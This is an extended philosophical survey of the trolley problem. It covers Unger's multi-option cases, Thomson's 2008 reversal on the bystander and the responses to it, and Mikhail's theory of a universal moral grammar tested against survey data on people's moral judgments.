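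He illustrates this with a bomb that will kill twelve people on a plateau. In one version the bomb is rolling towards a trapdoor, and the agent can let it drop into a canyon, where it will kill two. Very many people approve of this. In the other it is resting on a catapult, and fewer people approve of launching it into the canyon. Unger then combines the cases by putting both bombs on the plateau. Dropping the rolling bomb will now kill three, while launching the resting one will still kill two, and most people approve of launching it.

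Unger also suggests that pushing a man by hand brings bullies to mind, whereas operating skates by remote control is more like playing with a toy car. He says he could perhaps list another thirty-three such factors, which is worrying in a theory meant to replace an overcomplicated one. Norcross accused Kamm of adding a distinction whenever a verdict didn't fit, and Unger can add a psychological factor just as easily. His account of the skater is particularly loose, because almost any two people have something in common that would let us group them.

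The decoy effect may explain part of the pattern more simply. With either the skater or the light trolley, the agent uses remote control to send heavy people into the runaway trolley's path, but the light trolley option kills one more person, so using the skater looks better by comparison. This would explain why, in Unger's reports, people approve of using the skater only when the light trolley is also available. It doesn't explain why they approve of using the light trolley when the only other way to intervene is the switch.

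### Which verdict is distorted?

If the extra options change people's minds, they might do so for better or for worse, and Unger considers both possibilities. According to his Liberation Hypothesis, the middle options free us from distorting influences, so we see that we should reduce the harm. According to the rival Fanaticism Hypothesis, our most central values prohibit seriously harming innocent people, and the middle options make us lose sight of this.

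Kamm suggested one version of the rival hypothesis to Unger in conversation. On this version, people have some inhibition against turning a trolley onto anyone, and once they overcome it, they may feel a sudden impulse to approve of almost anything that reduces the number of deaths. Unger replies that a case with just the switch and the skater should then produce the impulse, yet most people still condemn using the skater in that case.

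The philosopher Bruce Russell proposed that people compare each option with the next and lose track of what matters. Unger answers that adding a single middle option is enough to make people approve of diverting the light trolley, and nobody should lose track of three options. He also rewrote that case to stress that the agent would be *using* the two passengers in a way sure to kill them, and people approved about as much as before.

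People may also simply be counting the victims. Unger therefore devised a version in which each option seriously harms exactly one person. If the agent does nothing, someone dies. In the middle options, someone loses a leg and a foot, or one leg, and in the last, the skater loses a foot. Most people approve of using the skater.

These replies count against particular accounts of how the options might mislead us, but they don't show that the options liberate us. People who have stopped thinking about what an agent may do to a person might well compare injuries instead of deaths. Wiegmann and Meyer point out that a utilitarian can say that having several options brings out our real intuitions, a nonconsequentialist can say that it corrupts them, and the change of verdict doesn't settle which is right.

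### Kamm's replies

Kamm (1998), in *Grouping and the Imposition of Loss*, compares Unger's technique to the framing effects made famous by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People often choose differently between the same outcomes when these are described as lives saved rather than lives lost. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't restore confidence in the original verdict, because presenting only two options is also a frame, and philosophers have relied on it in nearly all their trolley cases.

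She also denies that it is generally inconsistent to permit an act in one context and forbid it in another. Her example is the Principle of Secondary Permissibility, which lets an agent topple a man in front of a trolley, merely injuring him, when the agent would otherwise permissibly kill him. So adding an option can make a real moral difference.

But Kamm concedes that nothing like this happens in Unger's case. The man in her example is better off being toppled, whereas the skater gains nothing from the middle options, since neither would have hurt him. Her principle therefore can't reconcile the two verdicts, and if she keeps the verdict that using the skater is forbidden, she has to treat the other as a mistake.

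Her remaining objection is to Unger's psychology. She denies that grouping and protophysics account for our intuitions, and she sees nothing wrong with setting the resting bomb in motion. She also permits the agent in her Lazy Susan Case to set a motionless turntable moving, which should seem especially bad if protophysics explained our intuitions. But her verdict is good evidence only if other people share it.

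Unger may also have the order of explanation backwards. He thinks we judge that the agent may use the skater because we have come to see the skater as involved. But perhaps we call a person involved only after deciding that he may be harmed. Kamm allows that there may be exceptions, in which we first judge who is involved and that judgment determines what is permissible.

In a review that Kamm cites, David Lewis accepted Unger's explanation of the verdicts but denied that the factors were morally irrelevant. Unger's argument therefore depends on one claim about what causes our verdicts and another about what matters morally, and a critic needs to reject only one of them. Whether a bomb was already rolling seems morally irrelevant. A bystander's lack of involvement more plausibly protects him, but not if he loses this protection when somebody else's trolley comes into view.

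### Whether Unger also picks his verdicts

Unger set out to strengthen Peter Singer's argument for giving to famine relief, and Singer welcomed the book. Singer writes in *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics* that Unger's explanations are "devastating" for anyone who tests moral theories against intuitions about cases. He thinks they show that our verdicts depend on features that obviously have no moral significance. But the judgment that a feature obviously doesn't matter is itself an intuition, and Unger's argument needs several such intuitions.

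In Unger's Foot Case, sixty people will die of a disease unless the agent cuts off a stranger's foot, against his will, and makes an antidote from it. Most people say this would be seriously wrong. Unger argues that it would be good. He imagines an agent who can stop two bombs from killing twelve people only by taking a stranger's leg. People find this outrageous too. But when the agent could also send one of the bombs into a canyon, killing two or three people there, most approve of taking the leg, even though they say the extra options make no moral difference. Unger infers that taking the leg is also good without those options. Since most people think taking the leg is no better than taking the foot, he concludes that taking the foot is good as well.

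Unger therefore relies on a verdict about a case with four options and on two comparative judgments, and discards two verdicts about cases with two options. He says he put the heavy man on skates partly because pushing a man by hand is harder to accept, and he thinks we may need a fifth option to get widespread approval for a push. So he is prepared to add options until the verdict changes, whereas Kamm revises her principle when it doesn't fit a verdict.

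Unger openly says that substantive moral beliefs guide a liberationist in deciding which verdicts to trust, above all the belief that we must do a lot for innocent people in need. This position is consistent, but it means the skater case can't persuade anyone who doesn't already put reducing harm first. Such a person can accept that her verdicts are unstable and still think the four-option case misled her.

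Feldman (1998), in a review also titled *Living High and Letting Die*, found a further difficulty in the last chapter, where Unger proposes that to call an act wrong is to say that it falls too far short of the standards in force in the conversation. Ordinary conversations have lenient standards, so people who say that it is all right to throw away the envelope are speaking the truth, as Unger admits. Feldman thinks that most of us should give far more, but he objects that Unger's proposal undermines the book's main point, because it implies that these people have made no mistake.

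Unger says that his stricter judgments agree better with morality in the most important senses. Feldman replies that "important" and "morality" must then also take their meaning from the context. The objection applies to the skater case too. If adding several options merely puts people in a context with different standards, both verdicts could be true, and nobody would need liberating from either. In an earlier article, Unger listed ways to move people into a more demanding context, such as asking for a small donation and working up to a larger one. Leading people from a switch to a light trolley and then to a man on skates looks rather similar.

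Someone who accepts that our verdicts conflict could also resolve the conflict in the opposite direction. Unger mentions a view he calls negativism, on which we needn't even rescue a child from a shallow pond, and dismisses it as "repellently implausible". Kamm observes that a negativist is also freeing us from intuitions, but thinks the distorted ones are those that tell us to help. A less extreme reversal is possible in trolley cases. Unger starts from the judgment that one may turn the trolley and concludes that one may also use the skater, but one could start from the judgment that one may not use the skater and conclude that one may not turn the trolley. In 2008, Thomson came to deny that the bystander may turn the trolley, and like Unger, she argued by adding an extra option to the case.

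## Thomson's 2008 reversal on the bystander

By 2008 Thomson had been trying for more than thirty years to explain why a bystander may turn the trolley. After appealing to redirected threats and to rights, she offered another explanation in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). If six workmen draw lots for their places on the track, each is far more likely to end up among the five than alone on the spur. Before the draw, it is therefore in the interest of all six that a bystander should turn the trolley, and Thomson held that this is why he may. Graham (2017), in *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, objects that the same reasoning would let us push the heavy man off the footbridge if he were one of the workmen on his lunch break.

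According to Mahon, Thomson changed her mind because of Alex Friedman, one of her graduate students. Friedman went through the proposed solutions, including Thomson's, and argued that none of them worked. Friedman concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all, and Thomson agreed in *Turning the Trolley* (2008). If the bystander may neither throw the switch nor push the heavy man, there is no moral difference between the two cases to explain, and Thomson called the trolley problem a "nonproblem".

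The long failure to find a solution is only weak evidence for this. Kamm could reply that the right principle is complicated and people have not looked hard enough. Thomson also granted that many people find it obvious that the bystander may turn the trolley, so she needed a separate argument that they are wrong.

### The three-option case

In her new case, the bystander can throw the switch either way. If he throws it to the right, the trolley will kill one workman. If he throws it to the left, it will run onto a spur where he is standing himself, and kill him. He can also leave it alone and let the five die. Thomson argued roughly as follows:

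1. The bystander may not turn the trolley onto the workman when he could turn it onto himself. Other things being equal, someone who wants to do a good deed and can pay for it himself may not make another person pay.
2. He does not have to turn it onto himself, because morality does not require anyone to die for five strangers. If he is unwilling to die, he must let the five die.
3. In the ordinary Bystander Case he cannot pay the cost himself. But if he would not have paid it, he cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to make the workman pay.
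4. A bystander who *would* have paid it may not turn the trolley either. He cannot assume that the workman is equally altruistic, and the workman has no duty to consent to his own death. The bystander has a permissible alternative, which is to let the five die.

Without the last step, the permissibility of turning the trolley would depend on how noble the bystander was. Thomson did not find such nobility attractive. She could understand someone dying for his children, his friends or a cause. But she thought a man who volunteered at once on learning that five strangers needed his organs would show a serious moral defect, and she would not be proud of her children if they valued their lives so little.

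### Why the driver may still turn

The workman on the driver's side track has not consented to die either, so Thomson had to explain why the driver may turn. She argues that the driver has no innocent alternative, and compares him to a motorist whose brakes fail as he approaches five people in the street. If the motorist takes his hands off the wheel and runs them down, he can't claim that he merely let them die. The driver who fails to turn likewise kills five people unjustly, whereas a bystander who leaves the switch alone does nobody an injustice.

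Thomson therefore returned to Foot's view that killing is worse than letting die, which implies that the driver must turn. If he could steer so as to kill only himself, he would have to do that. According to Kamm, Thomson was prepared to give up her new argument about the bystander if it implied that the driver may not turn.

She also offered an error theory, an explanation of why so many people hold a verdict she now thought mistaken. In her view, how abhorrent a killing seems depends on how "drastic an assault" the agent has to make on the victim. Shoving a man off a bridge is a drastic assault, but the bystander at the switch is "merely turning a trolley", so people overlook that he too is killing someone.

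Kamm replies with her Two-Trolleys Case, in which the bystander turns a second trolley to knock the first off course. Here too he merely turns a trolley, but she doubts that people would approve. She also doubts that they would let him topple the heavy man by sending a second trolley up onto the bridge. She cites no survey for either guess, but Unger's reports support the first. Most people he describes condemned diverting a light trolley into the runaway one when this was the only way to intervene. If the first guess is right, the mildness of the assault can't be the whole explanation.

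### From three options to two

Thomson draws a conclusion about a two-option case from a three-option case, and Kamm questions this inference. For example, you may not kill a murderer if you can stop him by shooting him in the leg, but it doesn't follow that you may not kill him when there is no other way to stop him.

An obvious reply is that you would shoot the murderer in the leg if you could, whereas Thomson's bystander may refuse to sacrifice himself. It is harder to see how the mere presence of an option he may decline could matter. Kamm answers that a choice between oneself and another person may carry a special requirement to treat the two alike, perhaps by giving each an equal chance. This requirement would not apply when the agent's own life is not at stake. Kamm herself does not accept it, and thinks the bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman even in the three-option case.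 Thomson had considered tossing a coin but rejected it because she thought it unfair to expose someone to a one-in-two risk of death for a rescue the bystander need not carry out.

Graham agrees with Thomson about the three-option case but gives a different explanation. He holds that people have no rights against themselves. If I cut off your finger, I should ask your permission first and compensate you afterwards, but I owe myself neither if I cut off my own. So the bystander who dies for the five infringes nobody's rights, while one who sacrifices the workman infringes the workman's. Graham proposes that one should not infringe a right if one can achieve the same result without infringing any right at least as serious. In the Bystander Case, the bystander has no such alternative, so this rule does not forbid turning the trolley.

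He has a good test of the two explanations. Suppose a stranger who has freely agreed to die for the five is on the left-hand spur instead of the bystander. It still seems wrong to turn the trolley onto the unwilling workman. Thomson's claim about bearing the burden of one's own good deeds doesn't explain why, since the bystander bears no burden whichever way he turns the trolley. Graham's rule explains both verdicts, so there is good reason to think that we can't infer anything about the ordinary case from the three-option one.

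### Imposing a cost one would not pay

Thomson also assumes that if someone can't decently regard himself as entitled to do something, he may not do it. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, denies this. Suppose I would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives. I am in a poor position to blacken someone else's, but if that is the only way to save the five, I not only may but must do it. A president who dodged the draft when young might be embarrassed to introduce one, but whether he is permitted to depends on whether the country's military needs outweigh the loss of liberty, not on his past.

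A defender of Thomson can point out that I had a duty to give up my toenail, whereas the bystander has no duty to give up his life. Perhaps one may not impose a loss on someone else if one would have had no duty to bear it oneself. Shaver finds this version less certain than the verdict it is supposed to overturn. It also lacks an obvious justification. Morality may let me give special weight to my own life, and so not require me to die for the five, but that doesn't explain why I should give the same special weight to the workman's life.

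Kamm has several cases in which the agent seems free to impose a harm that nobody has a duty to accept. I may give evidence that convicts a defendant, though neither of us has to testify against himself. I may keep my life preserver if I need it, and let five people drown. But if I don't need it, I may throw it to the five rather than to one other person, who will then drown. I may also put a shield around the five even if the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else, though I would not use a shield that sent the trolley towards me.

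Her explanation is that imposing a loss on someone is different from demanding that he sacrifice himself. The bystander would be a hypocrite if he told the workman to volunteer, but he makes no such demand when he turns the trolley. Impartiality requires only that he accept that others may do the same to him. Of these cases, only the shield closely resembles the bystander's, since giving evidence kills nobody and keeping a life preserver from someone is letting him die rather than killing him. Thomson could reject the verdict on the shield too, but she would then have to forbid people to protect the five from a trolley by a purely defensive act.

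Shaver also rejects the idea that a bystander who is too frightened to die should do nothing. The bystander's best option is to turn the trolley onto himself, the second best is to turn it onto the workman, and the worst is to let five people die. Someone who fails to do the best thing does not usually improve matters by doing the worst. A bystander who feels disqualified by his own cowardice could hand the switch to somebody who would have died for the five. To forbid that person to turn the trolley onto the workman, Thomson would have to rely on the workman's lack of consent.

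### The workman's lack of consent

If the workman's lack of consent is enough to make turning the trolley wrong, then, as Shaver says, Thomson did not need the three-option case. People have always known that the workman does not consent, and most still think the bystander may turn the trolley.

Graham looks for counterexamples to the principle behind this step. In one, a sheriff in a Swedish village is about to execute five innocent boys. He offers a visitor, Chang, the "privilege" of shooting one of them, Sven, in which case the other four will go free. Sven withholds his consent because the sheriff will kill Sven's sister if he consents. Graham thinks Chang is permitted to shoot Sven but not required to. But Sven will die even if Chang declines, while the workman will live if the bystander does nothing, so Thomson could limit her principle to people who would otherwise survive.

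Graham's other case avoids this difficulty. A shepherd uses his crook to pull the five off the track, and the trolley runs on and kills a workman a hundred yards behind them. If the shepherd had left the five where they were, their bodies would have stopped the trolley. He clearly may rescue them, even without the workman's consent. Graham admits, though, that the shepherd may not count as *killing* the workman, just as someone who ducks a bullet doesn't kill the person behind him. So this case refutes a principle about causing people to suffer harm, but not one restricted to killing.

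A restricted principle would escape both counterexamples, but it would come close to a ban on killing an unwilling person to save five others when that person would otherwise live. People who accept the original verdict that the bystander may turn the trolley have no reason to accept such a ban.

### What people say about the three-option case

William FitzPatrick, in *Thomson's Turnabout on the Trolley* (2009), asked what supports Thomson's verdict on the three-option case. As Shaver summarises him, he objects that everyday examples of making others bear the burden of our good deeds don't settle what we may do when the harm is a side effect of diverting a threat. He adds that it wouldn't help her to say that the bystander must respect the workman as an equal, because another account of respect allows turning the trolley. Shaver replies that Thomson relies on neither idea, but simply expects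 us to agree with her about the case.

Many people do not. In *Moral judgments about altruistic self-sacrifice* (2011), Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser put the case to visitors to an online test. Di Nucci gives their figures in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*. When the bystander was a man called Jesse, 43 per cent said he should turn the trolley onto the other person, 38 per cent said he should turn it onto himself and 18.7 per cent said he should do nothing. When the question was about "you", the figures were 48, 33.7 and 18.2 per cent.

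Thomson's intuition is less at odds with common sense than Huebner and Hauser concluded. They called it radically at odds because so few people would let the trolley run on, but Thomson allows the bystander either to do nothing or to sacrifice himself, and between 52 and 57 per cent of participants chose one of these. Still, nearly half thought the bystander should turn the trolley onto the workman, which she expected her readers to find plainly unacceptable.

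Di Nucci objected that they had asked the wrong question, since Thomson's argument is about how the three-option case should affect our view of the original one. He therefore asked 152 people about both. One group answered the Bystander Case first and another answered the three-option case first. A third group began with a case with a stranger on each side track, which let him check whether any case with three options would have the same effect.

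| Case answered first | People | Said they should turn the trolley in the Bystander Case |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander Case | 45 | 67% |
| Three options, with two strangers | 32 | 56% |
| Three options, with self-sacrifice | 75 | 39% |

Di Nucci thinks this is just what Thomson's argument predicted. The difference between the top and bottom rows is statistically significant. But the difference between the two groups that began with three options is not, as he concedes in a note, so the experiment does not show that self-sacrifice in particular changed people's minds. He also asked what "you" should do rather than what would be permissible, and someone who thinks turning the trolley is optional could give either answer.

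His participants also seem to have been unusually reluctant to intervene. Half of those who began with the self-sacrifice case said that they should do nothing, compared with 18 per cent of Huebner and Hauser's participants, who read the same wording. Some of his participants who chose to do nothing may simply have repeated that answer in the Bystander Case.

Even if the effect is real, it could have more than one explanation. Di Nucci suggests that imagining one's own death on a side track may lead people to identify with the workman, or may help them see why killing him is wrong. A similar doubt applies to Unger's four-option case, where extra options made people *more* willing to sacrifice someone. Thomson and Unger can't both claim that the extra options help people judge more clearly unless they have some other way of telling when this happens.

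### Dropping a verdict or adding a clause

Kamm thinks the strongest argument for Thomson's conclusion is one Thomson did not give. A trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will block the path he needs to take to save five others. It seems that he should turn it right and let the five die rather than kill the one. If so, we need an explanation of why he may kill one person rather than let five die in the Bystander Case.

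Someone willing to give up verdicts could answer that he may not. Kamm keeps both verdicts and looks for a difference between the cases. She suggests that destroying something needed to rescue people differs morally from failing to stop a trolley that is about to hit them. The life-support machine example showed that this answer was incomplete, so she added the condition that the five must have a complaint. This follows her rule, quoted by Norcross, that one should not dismiss judgments as errors "just because they conflict with simple or intuitively plausible principles".

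The rule is useful because rejecting a verdict can be as ad hoc as adding a clause. A philosopher who dismisses every awkward verdict as a mistake can keep any principle she likes. Thomson's rejection of the verdict was not ad hoc, because she gave a reason for it that did not assume Foot's principle and tried to explain why people accept the verdict. Both the reason and the explanation are weak, however.

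Dropping a verdict also gives a philosopher much less freedom than adding a feature. In the earlier count, adding a sixth feature left more than two quadrillion rules that fit. If she keeps to five features but may reject at most one of the thirteen verdicts, she can choose among 14 × 2^19 rules, or about 7.3 million. The count treats all verdicts alike, however, and the one that Thomson rejected is among the most widely shared. Di Nucci cites an online test in which about 90 per cent of people said that the bystander may turn the trolley. A philosopher who rejects a verdict like this gives up far more evidence than Kamm would by abandoning her view of the tree trolley.

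Graham keeps the verdict and tries to support it with a shorter principle than Kamm's. He proposes that one may cause a harm that infringes someone's rights only if three conditions hold. The act must reduce the total harm. The event that prevents the greater harm must also cause the lesser one. And no infringement of the victim's serious rights may cause either the prevention or the lesser harm. In the Bystander Case, the trolley's turning away both saves the five and kills the workman. In Footbridge, the collision with the heavy man saves the five, but the agent causes that collision by shoving him, which infringes his rights.

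Graham has no full definition of the event that prevents a harm. In Loop, it could be the earliest event needed to save the five (the trolley turning) or the latest (the trolley hitting the man). His principle permits turning the trolley on the first reading and forbids it on the second. He counts this flexibility in the principle's favour because people disagree about Loop. But if the principle can fit either verdict, neither verdict is evidence for it.

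Foot's principle that negative duties outweigh positive ones is simpler than Graham's, but Mahon quotes Thomson's admission that she knew of no thoroughly convincing account of why it is true. Thomson thought the need for one was "among the most pressing in all of moral theory".

The principle also fails to fit the remaining verdicts. Thomson held that one must not kill five people if one can kill one instead, so she faces Kamm's objection to Foot that a driver who could not steer would have to topple the heavy man. Limiting the driver's special duty to driving well does not answer the objection, because he would certainly have to topple a rock onto an empty stretch of track if that would stop the trolley. To keep the principle as it stands, Thomson would have to accept that he must topple the man as well. If she instead added a clause about how the driver may kill, she would need to explain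 why the bystander may not kill in the same way, and would again face the problem she had hoped to dissolve.

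## Universal moral grammar as a defence of intricate principles

Thomson and Kamm each looked for a principle that would justify a set of verdicts. John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, asks what produces the verdicts. In his 2000 doctoral dissertation and in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), he argues that people who judge trolley cases unconsciously apply a system of rules, much as speakers apply the grammar of their language. He thinks part of this system is innate and common to all humans, and calls that part universal moral grammar. If he is right, an intricate principle may describe something people already know but can't put into words, and there is no reason to expect the description to be short.

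### Rawls's comparison with grammar

Adam Smith compared the rules of justice to the rules of grammar in 1759, and *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) traces the idea from Smith to Rawls. Rawls had Noam Chomsky's linguistics in mind when he suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a moral theory might describe our sense of justice the way a linguist describes a native speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical. Because speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical even if it is new to them, Chomsky inferred that they know general rules, though few of them can state any.

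Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, sets out Mikhail's two arguments from the analogy between morality and language. People can judge a potentially infinite variety of actions after encountering only a few, and Mikhail thinks the best explanation is that they know a moral grammar. He also argues from the "poverty of the moral stimulus" that children must start with some of their moral sense, because they acquire it so quickly and easily. This second argument depends on the first, because children can't acquire a moral grammar unless there is one.

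Mikhail also borrows two distinctions from linguistics. Competence is the knowledge that enables someone to make a certain kind of judgment, and performance is what she does on a given occasion, when she may be tired, hurried or biased. Operative principles are the rules that generate people's verdicts, while express principles are the ones they state when asked to explain those verdicts. Schwind (2017) explains in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy* that Mikhail infers operative principles from the pattern of people's verdicts, not from their explanations, which are often wrong.

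Theories of this kind can succeed at three levels. A theory is observationally adequate if it gets the recorded verdicts right. It is descriptively adequate if it states the rules that produce people's verdicts, so that it also covers cases nobody has yet asked about. It is explanatorily adequate if it also explains how children acquire those rules. Demont (2013) points out in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* that a list of verdicts is not enough for descriptive adequacy.

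These terms help clarify the complaint that Kamm merely redescribes her intuitions. In the earlier count, more than a million rules fitted the same twelve verdicts. All of them are observationally adequate, but at most one is the rule a given person follows. Kamm's critics in effect doubt that she has found that rule.

### From a story to a verdict

In the Footbridge Case, someone throws a man off a bridge, but the story doesn't mention means or side effects. On Mikhail's account, the listener works these out unconsciously. She picks out the relevant descriptions of what the agent does, puts the events in order and decides which caused which. She then labels a death as a bad effect and the prevention of a death as a good one.

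Next she assigns intentions. Unless the story suggests otherwise, she presumes that the agent is aiming at the good effect. Whatever leads up to it is then a means, and anything else that results is a side effect. Finally, she recognises certain events as wrongs that a lawyer would also recognise, above all battery, which is harmful contact without consent, and homicide. Mikhail draws the results as two trees in *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), the slides for a talk at a law school. In simplified form, they come to this:

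| | Bystander Case | Footbridge Case |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Throwing the switch; turning the trolley | Throwing the man (battery); making the trolley hit him (battery) |
| End | Preventing the trolley from killing the five | Preventing the trolley from killing the five |
| Side effects | The trolley's hitting the man (battery); his death (homicide) | His death (homicide) |

Moral rules are then applied to the tree to reach a verdict. One prohibits intentional battery and another intentional homicide. Mikhail's version of the DDE makes an exception for an act that involves battery or homicide only as a side effect, if the good outweighs the bad and no morally better option is available. The bystander's act meets these conditions, so he may throw the switch. In Footbridge the battery is a means, so throwing the man is forbidden.

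Mikhail's use of battery avoids the problem of closeness. He treats the man's death as a side effect even in Footbridge, so he could accept the claim of Foot's cavers that they did not intend their companion's death. He could still condemn them for blowing their companion up, because that is battery whether or not they intended him to die.

The trees also contain something like Kamm's noncausal flip side. In the Bystander tree, the turning of the trolley and the prevention of the five deaths have the same time label. In the Footbridge tree, the prevention comes later than the collision that causes it. But Mikhail's rules don't use this difference, and as they stand they don't explain the verdict on Foot's Gas Case, where the patient's death is a side effect and five lives outweigh one. If most people share that verdict, he will have to add a clause, and his grammar will look more like Kamm's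 theory.

Demont objects to the presumption of good intentions. He argues that if pursuing good and avoiding evil is an innate instinct, wrongdoers must have a defective instinct, and we should treat them rather than punish them. This objection seems to misread the presumption, which concerns how an observer interprets a story and no longer applies if the story includes a bad motive.

### Verdicts and explanations

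In 1998 Mikhail, Cristina Sorrentino and Elizabeth Spelke put the Bystander and Footbridge Cases to 40 people. Nearly everyone accepted throwing the switch but rejected throwing the man. Some participants were puzzled by their own answers. One wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable."

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with Mikhail as a co-author. About 5,000 visitors to a website answered at least one question. The first comparison included 2,646 people. Of those who read about Denise, a passenger who can turn a runaway train, 89 per cent said that she may do so, while 11 per cent of those who read about Frank said that he may shove a heavy man off a footbridge. The gap was about the same whether or not people had studied moral philosophy.

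Unlike Denise, Frank uses a man's body, but he also touches the man and exposes him to a new threat. The researchers therefore wrote two versions of the Loop Case in which the agent only throws a switch. In Ned's version, a heavy man on the loop would stop the train. In Oscar's, a heavy object would stop it, but a man is standing in front of the object. Hitting the man is a means of stopping the train in Ned's version and a side effect in Oscar's. Among 2,612 people, 56 per cent of those who read Ned's version said he may throw the switch, compared with 72 per cent for Oscar.

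This difference of 16 percentage points is good evidence that some people are sensitive to whether a harm is a means. It implies that at least one person in six would answer differently depending on which version they read. But the difference between Denise and Frank was 78 points, so something else probably explains most of that gap. Cushman (2014) reviews the psychology of the DDE and calls its effect on ordinary judgments "Lilliputian".

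Hauser and colleagues also asked people who had approved of Denise's act but not Frank's to explain the difference. They counted any real difference between the two stories as a sufficient explanation, whether or not it seemed morally relevant. After they set aside blank answers and those that added facts to the story, 70 per cent of the remaining 330 were still insufficient. Some people said they had a gut feeling. Others appealed to the number of lives in one case and to the wrongness of killing in the other, without saying why they had switched.

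Few people could be asked to explain a difference between Ned and Oscar, because only 5.8 per cent of those who read both versions in one session judged them differently. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had read just one version and showed them the other, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, a third approved of Oscar's act but not Ned's. The researchers ended up with only 23 usable explanations, three of which were sufficient.

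They suggest that people gave the same answer to both versions in one session because the stories looked so similar. But perhaps some people saw the difference and decided it did not matter. Unger's subjects likewise gave different verdicts on his two versions of the skater case, but said the extra options made no moral difference. The figure of 5.8 per cent therefore makes it harder to infer from the gap between Ned and Oscar that people endorse the distinction behind it.

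### Can people state the rules they follow?

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, distinguished three principles people might hold: that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it. They wrote 18 pairs of stories, six for each principle, and asked 332 people to rate each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory).

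In one group of stories, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar to stop it. Dennis pulls a lever to send the boxcar onto a side track, which drops a man in front of it as a side effect. Frank pushes a man in front of the boxcar by hand. On average, people rated Evan's act half a point lower than Dennis's, and Frank's about one point lower than Evan's. So in these stories physical contact made about twice as much difference as using the man as a means.

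All 18 pairs came out in the predicted direction, and 17 of the results were statistically significant. The researchers could probably guess what people would say, but unlike a philosopher who judges her own new cases, they could not control the answers.

They then reminded people which act in a pair they had rated as more permissible and asked why. They sorted the 526 usable explanations into categories that could overlap:

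| Difference between the stories | Gave a sufficient explanation | Said they were unsure how to explain it | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action or omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact or no contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Means or side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

The bottom row is what we would expect from Mikhail's distinction between operative and express principles. People respond to whether a harm is a means, but most can't say so. By contrast, most people could identify the contact principle, but some rejected it when they did. One person wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive".

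Cushman and colleagues conclude that only some moral principles are open to conscious reasoning, so they favour several systems of moral judgment over the single mechanism Mikhail proposed. Other psychologists accept the broader point that people can judge in line with a philosophical principle without being aware of it. Cushman and Greene (2011) add that some of these patterns of judgment are present by early childhood.

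### Does the grammar fit the verdicts?

Showing that people are sensitive to a distinction is easier than showing that Mikhail's rules generate their verdicts. His rules determine whether an act is permissible. They forbid Ned to throw the switch, since hitting the man is a means, yet 56 per cent of people said that he may throw it. The rules permit Oscar to throw the switch, but 28 per cent said that he may not.

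Kamm's PPH does no better. It seems to permit both acts, as the majority does, but it doesn't explain why more people approve of one than the other. A weaker DDE, on which using someone counts against an act without always ruling it out, would explain this difference. But it would have to be combined with something like the contact principle to explain why so few people approve of Frank's act.

Martin argues that minorities of this size are a serious problem for a supposedly universal grammar. He also points to differences between men and women, and to people's partiality towards the young, their relatives and members of their own group. Hauser and colleagues themselves found that 49 per cent of men and 61 per cent of women approved of Ned's act. Martin concludes that Mikhail has either put the wrong rules in the grammar or chosen the wrong model of moral judgment.

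A defender can reply that such results concern performance. Mahlmann (2023), in *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law*, observes that loud techno music affects how well people solve mathematical problems, but nobody studies techno to find out how people do mathematics. He thinks moral psychologists often make a comparable mistake, for example when they study how smells affect moral judgment. Favouring one's relatives could be another such distortion.

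This reply is harder to apply to Ned. According to Schwind, Mikhail takes answers to trolley cases as evidence of competence because participants are "disinterested third parties" with plenty of time to think. If these conditions remove the usual distortions, the answers about Ned are evidence of competence too. Mikhail could say that Ned's story is too complicated to follow, just as speakers reject some grammatical sentences because they have too many nested clauses. But participants also saw a diagram, and he would need to show that their answers change when they understand the story better.

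Demont sees a more general danger, because the psychologists who construct the theory of competence also decide which judgments reflect competence. If they discard a judgment because it conflicts with the theory, the theory's predictions become trivially true. This is the ad hoc objection applied to the choice of data rather than the choice of clauses. Mikhail can answer it by identifying a source of error in advance and checking whether the unwanted verdicts disappear when he removes that source.

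### Innateness, culture and rival mechanisms

In *Is Morality Innate*, Prinz (2007) accepts that people everywhere seem to have moral rules, but is not persuaded by the evidence that morality is innate. Nativists reply that very young children make moral distinctions, and Mahlmann cites research suggesting that they do so before they can speak. This is some evidence for an innate contribution, but it doesn't show that the contribution includes rules as specific as Mikhail's. He defines battery partly in terms of a person's "express, implied or hypothetical consent", and Demont finds it hard to imagine how anyone would check whether a small child has this concept. Shaun Nichols, among others, argues that children could learn such rules from ordinary evidence.

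But the reply to the ad hoc charge doesn't depend on innateness. English speakers follow the rules for forming English questions even though no child is born knowing them. Likewise, if people learn the DDE without noticing and then apply it, it is still an operative principle, and a theory that states it can be descriptively adequate even if Mikhail is wrong about how they acquired it.

Mikhail's claim of universality goes beyond the early evidence. People from 120 countries visited the website that Hauser and colleagues used, but 84 per cent of those in the comparison of Denise and Frank were from the United States, and everyone answered in English. Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili, in a University of Munich dissertation, questions whether the judgments are universal and points out that people agree more in some cultures than in others. Larger surveys have since covered many more countries.

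Marc Hauser has suggested that cultures may set the "parameters" of a shared moral grammar differently, as languages do with word order. This would allow for moral differences between cultures, but it would also make the theory harder to refute. Unless he says in advance which parameters there are and what settings they allow, he can explain any unexpected result by adding another parameter.

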